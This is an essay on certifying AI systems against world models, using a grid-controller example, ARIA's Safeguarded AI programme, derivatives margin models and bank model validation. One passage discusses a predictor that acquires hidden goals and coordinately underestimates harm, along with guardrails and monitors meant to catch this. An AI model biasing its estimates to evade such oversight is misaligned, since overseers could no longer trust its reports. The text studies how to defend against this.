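# One standard world model or several competing providers for AI safety certification

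## What a world model does in a safety certificate

A safety certificate is an authority's finding that a machine meets a stated limit on the harm it may cause. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices are certified before they enter service. No comparable regime exists for artificial intelligence, but some researchers have proposed one in which the developer of an AI system would have to show, by mathematical proof or something close to it, that the system keeps the risk of harm below a limit. Such a proof needs a description of the system's surroundings, because the harm happens there. This description is called a world model, and it predicts mathematically what happens when the AI system acts. Whoever supplies the world model has a large influence on which systems pass, so it matters whether everyone uses one standard model or several organisations compete to provide them.

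Suppose a company has built an AI controller for a regional electricity grid. Every five minutes, it decides which power stations run and how much power each produces. The regulator will accept the controller only if its probability of causing a major blackout is at most 0.001 per year. Operating experience alone cannot show that the controller meets this limit, because it would have to run for about 3,000 years without causing a major blackout to establish this with 95 percent confidence.

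*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the same criticism of testing in general. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that inference no longer holds if other motorists start driving more aggressively around it. For highly capable or safety-critical systems, the paper calls for a safety argument based on an explicit model of the world.

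### Model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. One is the safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they may be. For the grid, it would define a major blackout by how many households lose power and for how long, and set its maximum probability at 0.001. They want specifications to encode society's own criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

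The world model takes an action of the AI system and the state of its surroundings, and predicts what may follow, usually as probabilities. It need not describe everything, but it should cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where exact prediction is impossible, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. For human behaviour, which is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can list a range of things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the proof must then hold for each of them. A model of an electricity grid could treat households' responses to a price spike this way.

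The verifier takes in the AI system, the specification and the world model, and produces a guarantee. At best this is a formal proof; otherwise it is an upper limit on the probability of unacceptable harm (a harm bound) or an estimate that converges on such a limit as computing power grows. The AI system can stay a black box. Without a world model, the verifier cannot assess the outcomes of the system's actions. It could still check that the controller never orders a power station above its rated capacity, since that concerns only the controller's inputs and outputs, but it could not check whether the lights stay on, because that also depends on the grid.

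The guarantee holds only relative to the model, because the verifier does mathematics on a description of the grid. If that description leaves out a software fault that can disable protective relays in many substations at once, the fault could black out the region even though the proof is valid.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The grid examples below are illustrations.

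| Level | What serves as the world model | What this might be for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions lie hidden in the training data and the design of the AI system | The controller's own training records |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that outputs the next state of the grid without showing why |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from human science | An AI system that proposes many accounts of how failures spread, each with a probability |
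| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | A model of demand, weather and plant failure that power engineers have gone through |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Equations for lines and generators that provably omit nothing the physics allows |
| 5 | No world model; the specification must hold in every possible world | Suitable for "never sends a malformed command", hardly for "no blackout" |

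One system can mix levels, and a real grid model surely would, with a strong physical model of the wires and weaker models of the weather and the customers. A higher level also doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that interpretability and predictive accuracy may conflict where people are involved, so an audited model at level 3 could well predict demand less accurately than a black box at level 1.

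The upper levels are still mostly research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to some progress in work where systems learn world models with a measurable abstraction error, meaning a known gap between the simplified model and the environment it represents. Measuring the gap is useful because its size determines how far a proof based on the model can be trusted.

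### What an error in the model costs

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose a proof covers n steps and there is reason to believe that the model errs with probability at most e at each step. Then a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. The proof applies to reality as long as the model has been right at every step so far. If it has, the chance that it is also right at the next step is at least 1 − e, and multiplying this over all n steps gives the formula.

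The grid controller acts every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. If the model errs at most once in a million steps, thechance of a year without a model error is at least (1 − 0.000001)^105,120, or about 0.90. Even a flawless proof that the controller never causes a blackout in the model would therefore leave a risk of up to 10 percent a year unaccounted for, a hundred times the limit of 0.001. To meet that limit, the error rate would have to fall below roughly one in 105 million steps, or one error in a thousand years of dispatch. Model error could then still take up the whole limit, leaving no room for the blackouts that the model itself predicts.

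The formula gives a worst case. Most errors in a grid model would be harmless, since a demand forecast that is off by one percent does not cause a blackout. A provider can also lower the error rate by widening the model's ranges so that reality rarely falls outside them, but wider ranges make it harder to prove any controller safe. The main difficulty is that the proof does not supply e, so somebody has to estimate it. Ten years of grid records contain only about a million five-minute steps, far too few to demonstrate an error rate of one in a hundred million.

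Records of ordinary operation may also overstate the model's accuracy. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A controller searching for low-cost dispatch plans will tend to find plans that the model wrongly predicts will go well. The survey concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, and that a model used to evaluate another system is good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that system and covers the conditions in which the system will work. If the developer had trained the controller in the same model later used to certify it, a flaw in the model could go unnoticed at both stages.

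Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for world models. A model can carry its own uncertainty into the proof. An AI system able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate modelling is possible. And every other approach to safety also rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. The reply about elaborate plans is of little help with the grid, where a controller can cause a blackout through ignorance. The point about explicit assumptions matters more here, because outsiders can inspect and dispute written assumptions, as third-party certification requires.

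### Scientist AI as a source of models and harm bounds

Engineers write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with people or whole economies, Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to do much of the modelling, in which case the certificate depends on the AI system that produced the model. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the Canadian nonprofit LawZero, has a design for such a system called Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). One component generates causal theories that explain the available observations and weighs them by probability. A second, the inference machine, takes a question and returns the probability of an answer. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, and its designers intend it to have no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate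 the probability that another system's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

In a certification regime, it could supply the theories as a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at level 2, or level 4 if the result passes further checks. It could also supply the harm bound directly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out how, assuming that several theories fit the data and one of them is true. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm goes wrong when the true theory is in the minority. Taking the most pessimistic estimate is safe, but the decision then depends on the most far-fetched theory. As a compromise, the paper takes the most pessimistic estimate among the theories that remain plausible.

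Suppose three theories of how blackouts start fit the grid records, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The yearly risk from the controller is 0.0002 under the first, 0.0005 under the second and 0.004 under the third. The weighted average is 0.000465, well under the limit. The cautious rule gives 0.004, which is over the limit, so the controller fails certification.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − d, the cautious figure is never lower than the true risk. The proof requires that the true theory is among the candidates and that the cut-off for "plausible" is below d times the probability the system gave the true theory before seeing any data. A theory counts as plausible if its probability, divided by the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories, is at least the cut-off. If the true theory's starting probability was one in a thousand and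 d is 0.01, the cut-off must be below 0.00001, which admits some very odd theories. In practice nobody knows the true theory's starting probability, so the cut-off is a judgement.

Bengio and colleagues also tried the rule on a toy problem, a simulated gambling machine with ten levers that explodes if the payout exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, a very low cut-off made the guardrail reject almost every action. With a cut-off close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Settings in between did about as well as the plain average. The theorem gives a real bound but no way to keep it from being uselessly high. They list this as an open problem, along with the amount of computation needed to calculate the probabilities.

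Another worry is that the predictor might acquire goals during training and bias its estimates to serve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's safety case of July 2026, addresses this with two features of the design. First, the training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain human statements instead of imitating them. Second, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. A predictor with the goal of causing a disaster would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training signal encourages this.

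The central theorem of Bengio and colleagues sets an upper bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. To get the bound, take the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors with about the same training error. Then multiply it by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The proof takes a few lines if one assumes that this factor has a limit. For example, if the share were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the bound would be one in a million. These figures are invented, because Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity is directly computable in practice. Experiments could refute a claim that the share is small, but could not certify it on their own.

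The case establishes a conditional result about hidden goals, for a design whose data-preparation step exists only as a list of requirements. LawZero's own *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The case does not cover misuse, honest mistakes from lack of data or computing power, larger agents built around the predictor, or deployments in which several such predictors interact. Most important for certification, it measures safety against the best beliefs the data support rather than against the world as it is. If the grid records contain no trace of the relay fault, even a perfectly honest predictor will underestimate the risk of that fault.

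The theorem concerns how much releasing predictions raises the odds of harm compared with withholding them, so it does not give an authority the yearly probability it must compare with 0.001. The theorem also treats withholding as the safe default, but on a power grid, a controller that declines to act may itself cause a blackout.

### Where the research stands

Britain has put public money into the main ideas of guaranteed safe AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. The programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies the AI's actions before they take effect.

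Both halves of that plan have changed. In November 2025 the agency stopped the track that was to fund specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive by default. In May 2026 his successor, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from machine learning to open-source tools for modelling and verification, including a common modelling language, and that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned funding call for physical control systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Energy dispatch remains on Ammann's list of possible applications. So if certification against world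 models comes at all, it may well start with a national or sectoral authority, like the one in the grid example, rather than a worldwide gatekeeper.

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described strong guarantees, even for fairly simple properties of software, as a heavy burden on scarce specialists. AI systems have since become much better at formal mathematics, and proofs are getting easier to produce. Checking them was already easy, since a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. Ammann concludes that as proof search scales up, trust in a result depends more on the specifications and assumptions around the proof, which people must examine carefully. The world model is the largest of those assumptions, and a proof that relies on it cannot show whether it fits the grid.

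### Four roles and four arrangements

In the grid example, the developer is the company that wants its controller certified. A provider builds and maintains the world model of the regional grid, and an independent validator examines whether that model is fit for this use. The certifying authority accepts world models, sets the decision rule, and issues or withdraws certificates. Each certificate names the world model and version it relies on. The authority can err by certifying a controller that exceeds the limit (a false certificate) or by refusing one that meets it (a false refusal).

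In their definition, Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over many, but they do not say how many providers there should be. An authority could settle that question in at least four ways.

Under a single reference, every developer's controllers are checked against the same model of the grid. Under open choice, the developer picks a provider from the authority's list of accepted ones. With an assigned panel, the authority picks two or more providers for each case. A reference plus challengers uses a public model for every case and adds accepted private models. With a panel or challengers, the authority may receive two different harm bounds for the same controller, such as 0.0004 from one provider and 0.002 from another, with the limit between them.

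## Deciding what must be the same for everyone

An authority that receives harm bounds of 0.0004 and 0.002 for the same controller needs to know why they differ. The two providers may disagree about how the grid behaves, which is useful to know. But they may also have counted different events as a major blackout, used different outage records, or defined "overload" differently. The authority can remove these accidental differences without requiring everyone to use one model, because it can standardise five things separately: the safety specification, the modelling language, the data, the acceptance tests and the world model itself.

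### Five candidates for a common standard

The case for a common standard is strongest for the safety specification. If one developer defines a blackout as at least 50,000 households losing power and another as at least 200,000, both can report a probability below 0.001 while giving the public different protection. The baseline has to be common too. Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. On a grid that already has blackouts, a limit on the added risk is looser than the same limit on the total. These are choices about how much risk people should bear, and a provider has no standing to make them. A common specification will suit some places less well, since a remote town with a single supply line may care about outages that a city would hardly notice. It also constrains every provider's world model, because in the framework Dalrymple and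 colleagues describe, the specification is written in the model's terms. If the specification limits how many households can lose power, an authority cannot apply it to a model that tracks only substations.

With a common modelling language, one verifier can read every provider's model, and reviewers need to learn only one notation. However, no provider can model anything the language cannot express.

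Common data, such as a shared archive of outages, weather and demand, make it cheaper for new providers to enter. When two models built from the same records disagree, the difference comes from the modelling. But every provider also gets the same gaps. If the archive contains no relay software fault, all the models may leave it out, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right. An authority could treat the archive as a minimum and let providers add their own records.

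Acceptance tests are the checks a world model must pass before the authority relies on it, for instance reproducing how twenty past disturbances spread. Dalrymple and colleagues write that standardised tests of AI systems give assurances that are "auditable and comparable across systems", but they place these tests only at level 2 on a scale of verification methods that runs from 0 to 10. The same trade-off applies to tests of world models. Level 3 tests have a fixed template and random contents. The template might be that two lines fail within ten minutes on a hot evening, with the lines picked at random. Providers would then know what kind of test to expect without being able to memorise the answers.

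Standardising the world model is the most extensive option, because a single model also fixes the language and variables everyone uses. It leaves the authority with no other model of the grid to check it against.

### The case for a single reference

A single reference makes results comparable. Suppose controller A has a harm bound of 0.0004 from model X, and controller B has one of 0.0007 from model Y. A looks safer. The authority then runs both controllers in both models and gets these invented results:

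| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| Controller B | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |

B's bound is lower than A's in both models, and A looked safer only because model X is more lenient. All four figures are under the limit of 0.001, so an authority that only wants to know whether a controller passes could ignore the ranking. The ranking matters to a developer who fails under a strict model while a rival passes under a lenient one, and to anyone tracking whether controllers are getting safer over the years. Even with a shared model, the ranking is uncertain, because B's developer may only have found a tighter proof.

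Interoperability matters when one proof builds on another. Dalrymple and colleagues describe compositional reasoning, in which engineers split the safety claim for a whole system into smaller claims about its parts and state in a contract what each part may assume about the others. A battery manufacturer might prove that its battery delivers 50 megawatts within a second whenever the grid frequency falls below 49.8 hertz, and the grid controller's proof could then use this guarantee. But if the manufacturer's model uses the average frequency over the last ten seconds, while the grid model uses the frequency at each instant, the battery may respond too late in a sudden disturbance. The combined proof would then be invalid even though each proof is valid on its own. A single world model would prevent this, but so would an agreed definition of frequency, with each side free to model the rest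 as it likes. Interoperability is therefore a stronger argument for common variables where models meet than for a common model.

The clearest advantage of a single reference model is that it is easier to audit. Every grid engineer, academic and rival developer examines the same model, and a flaw that one of them finds is fixed for everyone. With four models, the same experts must divide their time or be paid to do the work four times. This advantage depends on publishing the reference, since a secret one would have no more reviewers than a secret private model. Even then, reviewers find it easier to criticise a published equation than to notice a hazard missing from the model.

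### ARIA's common substrate

ARIA's programme is trying to get much of this interoperability without choosing a single model or even a single modelling language. Engineers already describe voltages with differential equations, random plant failures with Markov processes, and switching between operating modes with hybrid automata. Ammann argues that building any one of these languages into the tools would limit the tools' uses too early. The programme instead aims for a common mathematical layer in which specialists can express their own languages and combine the results.

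Its theoretical basis is category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how objects relate and how relations combine. Circuits, flow charts and many modelling languages are all collections of objects connected under specific rules, so Ammann expects one substrate to represent them all. The substrate should handle discrete and continuous systems, and both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. The plan is to produce a version-controlled reference definition of what each expression means and how models combine.

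Ammann compares the most ambitious form of this with the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd published in 1970, and with SQL, the database language based on it. Codd proposed treating data as tables on which one could perform exact operations, regardless of what the machine did underneath. But two banks can both use SQL and still disagree about what counts as an active customer. Similarly, two grid models could share ARIA's substrate and define frequency differently, so an authority would still need an agreed vocabulary.

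The programme also aims to let organisations share verified artefacts, such as models and proofs, in a form that recipients can rely on. A regulator might accept a vendor's safety case, or one team might build on a component that another has verified. The recipient then needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the version of the system it received. Where the contents are confidential, Ammann suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let an outsider check a claim without seeing the private information behind it, though adapting them to this scale needs more research. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and it is not yet settled who will maintain the tools and their standards after that.

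### How derivatives firms came to share a margin model

Finance has a working example of competitors adopting one model. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. When two firms trade derivatives without a clearing house, each risks the other defaulting while owing it money. International regulators' September 2013 guidelines require covered firms to give each other collateral against this risk, called initial margin. Firms can take the amount from a fixed schedule or calculate it with a model, in which case it must cover losses over ten days in 99 percent of cases.

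The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, considered both the schedule and private models unworkable. ISDA's *Standard Initial Margin Model for Non-Cleared Derivatives* (2013) estimated that the schedule would require over €8 trillion of collateral, compared with €0.7 trillion in the regulators' study of model-based margins. Under private models, a firm that wanted to check another firm's demand for margin would have to rebuild that firm's model and maintain the same data, and repeat this for everyone it traded with. Most of the dealers' clients could not do this. ISDA expected the effort of settling disputes during a market crisis to make the crisis worse.

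Its answer was the Standard Initial Margin Model, or SIMM, which firms began to use in September 2016. In the 2013 design, each firm works out how much its portfolio would gain or lose if a given market rate moved slightly, then multiplies this sensitivity by a prescribed shock. A prescribed formula combines the results into one margin figure. For example, if a portfolio loses €20,000 for every 0.01 percentage point rise in interest rates, and the shock is half a percentage point, that part of the margin comes to €1 million. Firms may use their own pricing models to calculate the sensitivities, so even this standard covers only the part on which two parties most need to agree. ISDA warned that the inputs could still differ.

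ISDA publishes the methodology, and a governance forum and an executive committee oversee it. *10 Years of the ISDA SIMM* (O'Malia, 2026) reports that more than 400 groups of firms use the model, regulators in over 40 countries permit it, and ISDA has updated it 17 times. O'Malia is ISDA's chief executive and calls the model a success, but these figures do show that competitors can share a model for a decade. Under the governance framework (ISDA, 2024), each firm must also monitor whether the margin is adequate for each trading partner, report problems to ISDA and remedy shortfalls.

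Deciding how often to recalibrate has been harder. The founding paper proposed updating margins perhaps once a year rather than with every market swing, because sudden demands for collateral in a crisis could push more firms into default. After the model was criticized for its performance in 2020, ISDA added quarterly checks that could trigger an extra recalibration. This cut the longest delay between a market shock and a recalibration from 23 months to 8, according to FOW (2023). The first extra recalibration took effect in July 2023, following backtesting failures in late 2022 (cases where the margin would have fallen short). *Why Isda ditched ‘off-cycle’ updates for Simm* reports that firms disliked the unscheduled change and regulators wanted more predictability, so ISDA announced a fixed timetable that September.

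ISDA has recalibrated the model twice a year since 2025. One round reviews every parameter and the other reviews only the main risk weights. The Full FX's *ISDA SIMM to Move to Semi-Annual Calibration* puts each cycle at about seven and a half months. The version in ISDA (2025) used data to the end of June 2025 and took effect on 6 December. The next version, in ISDA (2026), used data to the end of December and took effect on 11 July 2026. On this timetable, a shock in early January misses the December cut-off and doesn't affect the margin for roughly eleven months, so the predictable schedule makes the margin somewhat slower to respond.

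### One validator for one model

The European Union has now made the European Banking Authority (EBA) the single validator of this common model. The EBA's *Validation of pro forma-initial margin models* attributes this to a coordination problem, since a single user or national regulator is unlikely to significantly change a model that many firms depend on. The EBA therefore examines the model's calibration, design and range of risks covered for the whole Union, while national authorities still authorise each firm to use it.

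This role began on 1 March 2026. The EBA (2026) planned to invite applications from August and expected to issue its first validation decision in the fourth quarter. In the meantime, firms that have applied to their national authorities may continue to use SIMM. In August, the EBA (2026) also proposed that firms report regularly on the model's use and performance, with the first data due in early 2028. The first validation will therefore come before those reports and rely largely on documentation from ISDA.

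SIMM best supports using a single reference where two parties must arrive at the same number. Aircraft collision avoidance is similar, because two pilots need compatible instructions. ISDA contrasts margin models with the models banks use to calculate their own capital, which can be slower and less transparent because trading partners do not have to verify them every day. Certifying a grid controller is more like calculating capital, because one authority examines one controller over months and no rival has to reproduce the harm bound by the next day. Avoiding disputes would again be a reason for a single reference if neighbouring grid operators had to agree daily on how much reserve power each should hold.

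### Tuning to a fixed model

A fixed, public model also lets developers see which risks it misses. ISDA conceded in 2013 that with any three risk factors, someone can always combine four positions so that the portfolio shows no risk, as "a matter of simple linear algebra".

Suppose the model includes only three movements of interest rates, in which the curve of rates shifts, tilts or bends into a parabola. Take a portfolio of contracts at four evenly spaced maturities, whose values change by 1, −3, 3 and −1 when their respective rates rise by one unit. In a shift, every rate rises by one unit, so the portfolio's value changes by 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0. In a tilt, the rates rise by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and the change is 1 − 6 + 9 − 4 = 0. In a bend, they rise by 1, 4, 9 and 16 units, and the change is 1 − 12 + 27 − 16 = 0. The portfolio's risk under the model is therefore zero, but it loses three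 units of value if only the second rate rises by one unit.

A grid controller searching for cheap plans can find such a gap without anyone intending it. If the reference model treats relay failures at different substations as unrelated, routing more power through substations with identical relay software looks cheap and safe. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, as a danger for safety specifications. The same danger applies to a reference model. When every developer optimises against the same one, controllers from different companies can end up with the same weakness.

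ISDA replied that a margin model should cover typical portfolios, and that a firm worried about an unusual one can always ask for more margin. This works tolerably well in derivatives because the firm that would bear the loss can demand the extra margin. Households cannot do that with a grid controller, so the authority would have to look for unusual behaviour on their behalf. Random test cases would help against memorised answers, but not if the template omits the hazard. Ammann also proposes monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs. A monitor could detect relays failing together, but possibly only after the blackout had begun. A second world model would catch the problem earlier, provided it did not also treat relay failures as unrelated.

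### Replacing an incumbent

A validator finds it harder to reject a model once everyone depends on it. Under the EBA's *Decision on arrangements for ISDA SIMM validation* (2026), the EBA must approve the model if ISDA has supplied the required information, unless approval would be "manifestly inappropriate" in view of market conditions or financial stability. The EBA's stated reasons are SIMM's wide use and the risk of market disruption. If ISDA stops cooperating, the EBA must withdraw approval, except where withdrawal would endanger financial stability or market integrity. That exception could matter a great deal for a model that most of the market uses. Ownership is a further obstacle, because although anyone can read the methodology, ISDA includes a patent notice in *SIMM Version 2.8+2512* (2026) and tells service providers to seek a licence.

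SIMM's 17 updates are evidence that a single standard can change, but much of that flexibility is in its numbers. The EBA requires validation for changes to the model's structure or the kinds of risk it covers, but not for new risk weights or correlations. In a grid model, updating failure rates would be easy. It would be harder to add the possibility that relays fail together, since that could put every certificate issued under the old model in doubt at once. The authority would then have a strong reason to postpone the most important change.

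### A hazard that no provider can express

Competition between providers does not fix a defect in the language they share. Suppose the language can describe relay failures only as independent events, each with a probability of 0.001 a year. Every provider will then calculate the chance that twenty particular relays all fail in the same year as 0.001 to the power of 20, or 10⁻⁶⁰. But the probability that a single faulty software update disables all twenty might be 0.0005 a year, which is half the limit for blackouts. Four competing providers would then agree on a figure that is too low by more than fifty orders of magnitude.

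ARIA's plan addresses this by keeping the substrate broad enough for new languages, so a provider could add a common cause of failure without waiting for permission. The official vocabulary can still be too narrow. If it records whether a relay works but not which software the relay runs, one provider may model a software fault internally and have no way to pass it on to another. Similarly, ISDA made extensibility one of its nine criteria for SIMM because a model with a fixed set of risk factors has to be able to take in new ones.

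An authority can therefore require a core vocabulary, let providers extend it, and ask each provider to list the hazards it knows about but cannot yet express. The harm bound would not include those hazards. But if the relay fault were on the list, the authority could require a backup that does not depend on the relay software before certifying the controller.

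## Admitting a provider: independent validation as banks practise it

A provider can use the required vocabulary, data and definitions and still build a poor model of the grid. Before an authority relies on the model, someone who gains nothing from a favourable verdict has to examine it. Banks routinely do this with the models they use to approve loans, value investments and calculate how much capital they need. The process is called model validation, and bank supervisors have been writing guidance on it for more than two decades.

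The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. It was the main American text until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which went out to supervisors with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The British counterpart is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The three texts describe much the same work but differ on who should do it.

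### What a validator does

A validation starts with the conceptual soundness of the model's design. The validator reads the documentation, asks whether the theory, variables and data suit the intended use, and compares the design with alternatives. For a power grid model, she might ask why it treats relay failures at different substations as independent, and what evidence supports that assumption.

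She also changes the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs move by a sensible amount, then changes several at once to find unexpected interactions. If one percent more summer demand doubles the harm bound, she has to find out whether the model is unstable or the grid is that close to its limit. She tries extreme inputs to find where the model stops working. The Prudential Regulation Authority uses the term "operating boundaries" for the range of data behind a model's estimates, and tells banks to assume that using the model outside that range is riskier. A grid model fitted to ten mild winters would be outside its boundaries in a severe one.

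The next step is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the modellers did not use to build the model. Value at risk, for example, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. At that rate, losses should exceed the figure two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. If the model's figure is half the true one, and daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it on about 31 days. A validator would notice within a few months at most, and would then check whether the model omits something important, has the wrong form, or is sound and the losses were bad luck. The validator would also check the timing, since several large misses in one week suggest a different fault from the same number spread over a year.

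Monitoring continues as long as the bank uses the model. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without permission. They also compare the model with others. The Federal Reserve and OCC call this benchmarking and warn that a close match can give false comfort. Staff also record every time users overrule the model. If dispatchers regularly reject a grid model's forecasts during storms and turn out to be right, the provider should revise the model.

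### Effective challenge

The principle behind independent validation is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve and OCC define as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They say it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Even a competent validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on approving the model, and lacks influence if management can ignore their objections.

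The people who use a model also challenge it, but the agencies warn that users rarely question a result that benefits them. A grid developer would dispute a harm bound of 0.002 but accept one of 0.0004. Complaints from developers will therefore help an authority find models that are too strict, but will very seldom help it find ones that are too lenient.

All three texts want validators to be objective, but they ask for different arrangements to secure it.

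| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally, people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict | Experts with enough independence to stay objective | Validators whose reporting lines are separate from those of developers and owners |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model, its changes and the data | Depends on the model's risk tier |
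| Force | Supervisory guidance | Guidance; ignoring it brings no supervisory criticism in itself | Supervisory expectations, but not conditions for approving a bank's capital model |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope | The same principles apply whatever the technology |

The 2011 guidance already let developers do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work critically. It states that independence "is not an end in itself" and asks supervisors to judge it by results, such as a record of models that banks had changed after validation. SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, goes further, stating that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

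For a bank this is a reasonable position, since a separate department adds little if its checks are superficial. It suits certification less well, because an authority can see who employs and pays a validator before the work begins, but would have to repeat much of the work to judge its rigour. Banks also have a reason to want honest validation, because a bad model can lose them money, whereas if a provider's grid model is wrong, the resulting blackout falls on households rather than on the provider. The British rule on separate reporting lines is therefore a better starting point for an authority, although it still allows the validator and the modeller to work for the same company.

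### Where the rules stand on AI

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law resulting from poor model management. Its principles cover conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. A language model that writes causal theories of how blackouts start, as envisaged in some proposals for world models, would fall outside the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, says the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI.

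In November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a separate framework for the excluded systems that takes its title from a recent executive order's term for AI. It is written for bank examiners and does not bind banks either. The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, and it judges risk by what a system is allowed to do rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple rules-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt the independence of their checks to how fast a system changes and how much it relies on outside suppliers. The summary also mentions monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

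Britain has kept one set of principles for all technologies, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models. The *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) made small changes in April 2026. They clarify that meeting the principles is not a condition of that permission and tell these banks to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 too. The PRA has also discussed AI under the principles with 21 firms, according to CMS's *PRA*. The Bank of England and the PRA are keeping the technology-neutral approach under review, as TLT's *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI* reports.

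In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partners tell banks to assess risk across all their models together, because shared assumptions, data or methods can make several models fail at once. The 2011 text uses almost the same wording. This matters especially for an authority with several providers. If it has admitted three grid models built on one set of relay records, it should hesitate before counting a fourth such model as independent evidence, however well that model does in its own validation.

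### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan's separate model review group approved a faulty model. The bank's Chief Investment Office held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Other traders called the man behind the positions the London Whale. In January, the positions pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit for several days. A modeller in the same office had been developing a new value-at-risk model, and managers who expected it to produce a lower figure pressed the reviewers to finish quickly. The reviewers approved the model at the end of the month, and the office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million.

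JPMorgan's internal task force reported in January 2013 that the reviewers had required only limited back-testing and knew that staff copied data by hand into the spreadsheets used for the calculation. One formula was meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead. The sum is twice the average, so the formula halved every measured change and made the market look calmer than it was. The bank abandoned the model in May 2012, and the positions lost about $6.2 billion that year.

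In the lecture slides *Model Risk Governance*, Osterrieder (2025) sums up the case as traders modifying the model to reduce the risk it reported. The formula seems to have been an honest mistake and did not create the losing positions, but it helped bring the office back under its limit while the traders were still adding to those positions.

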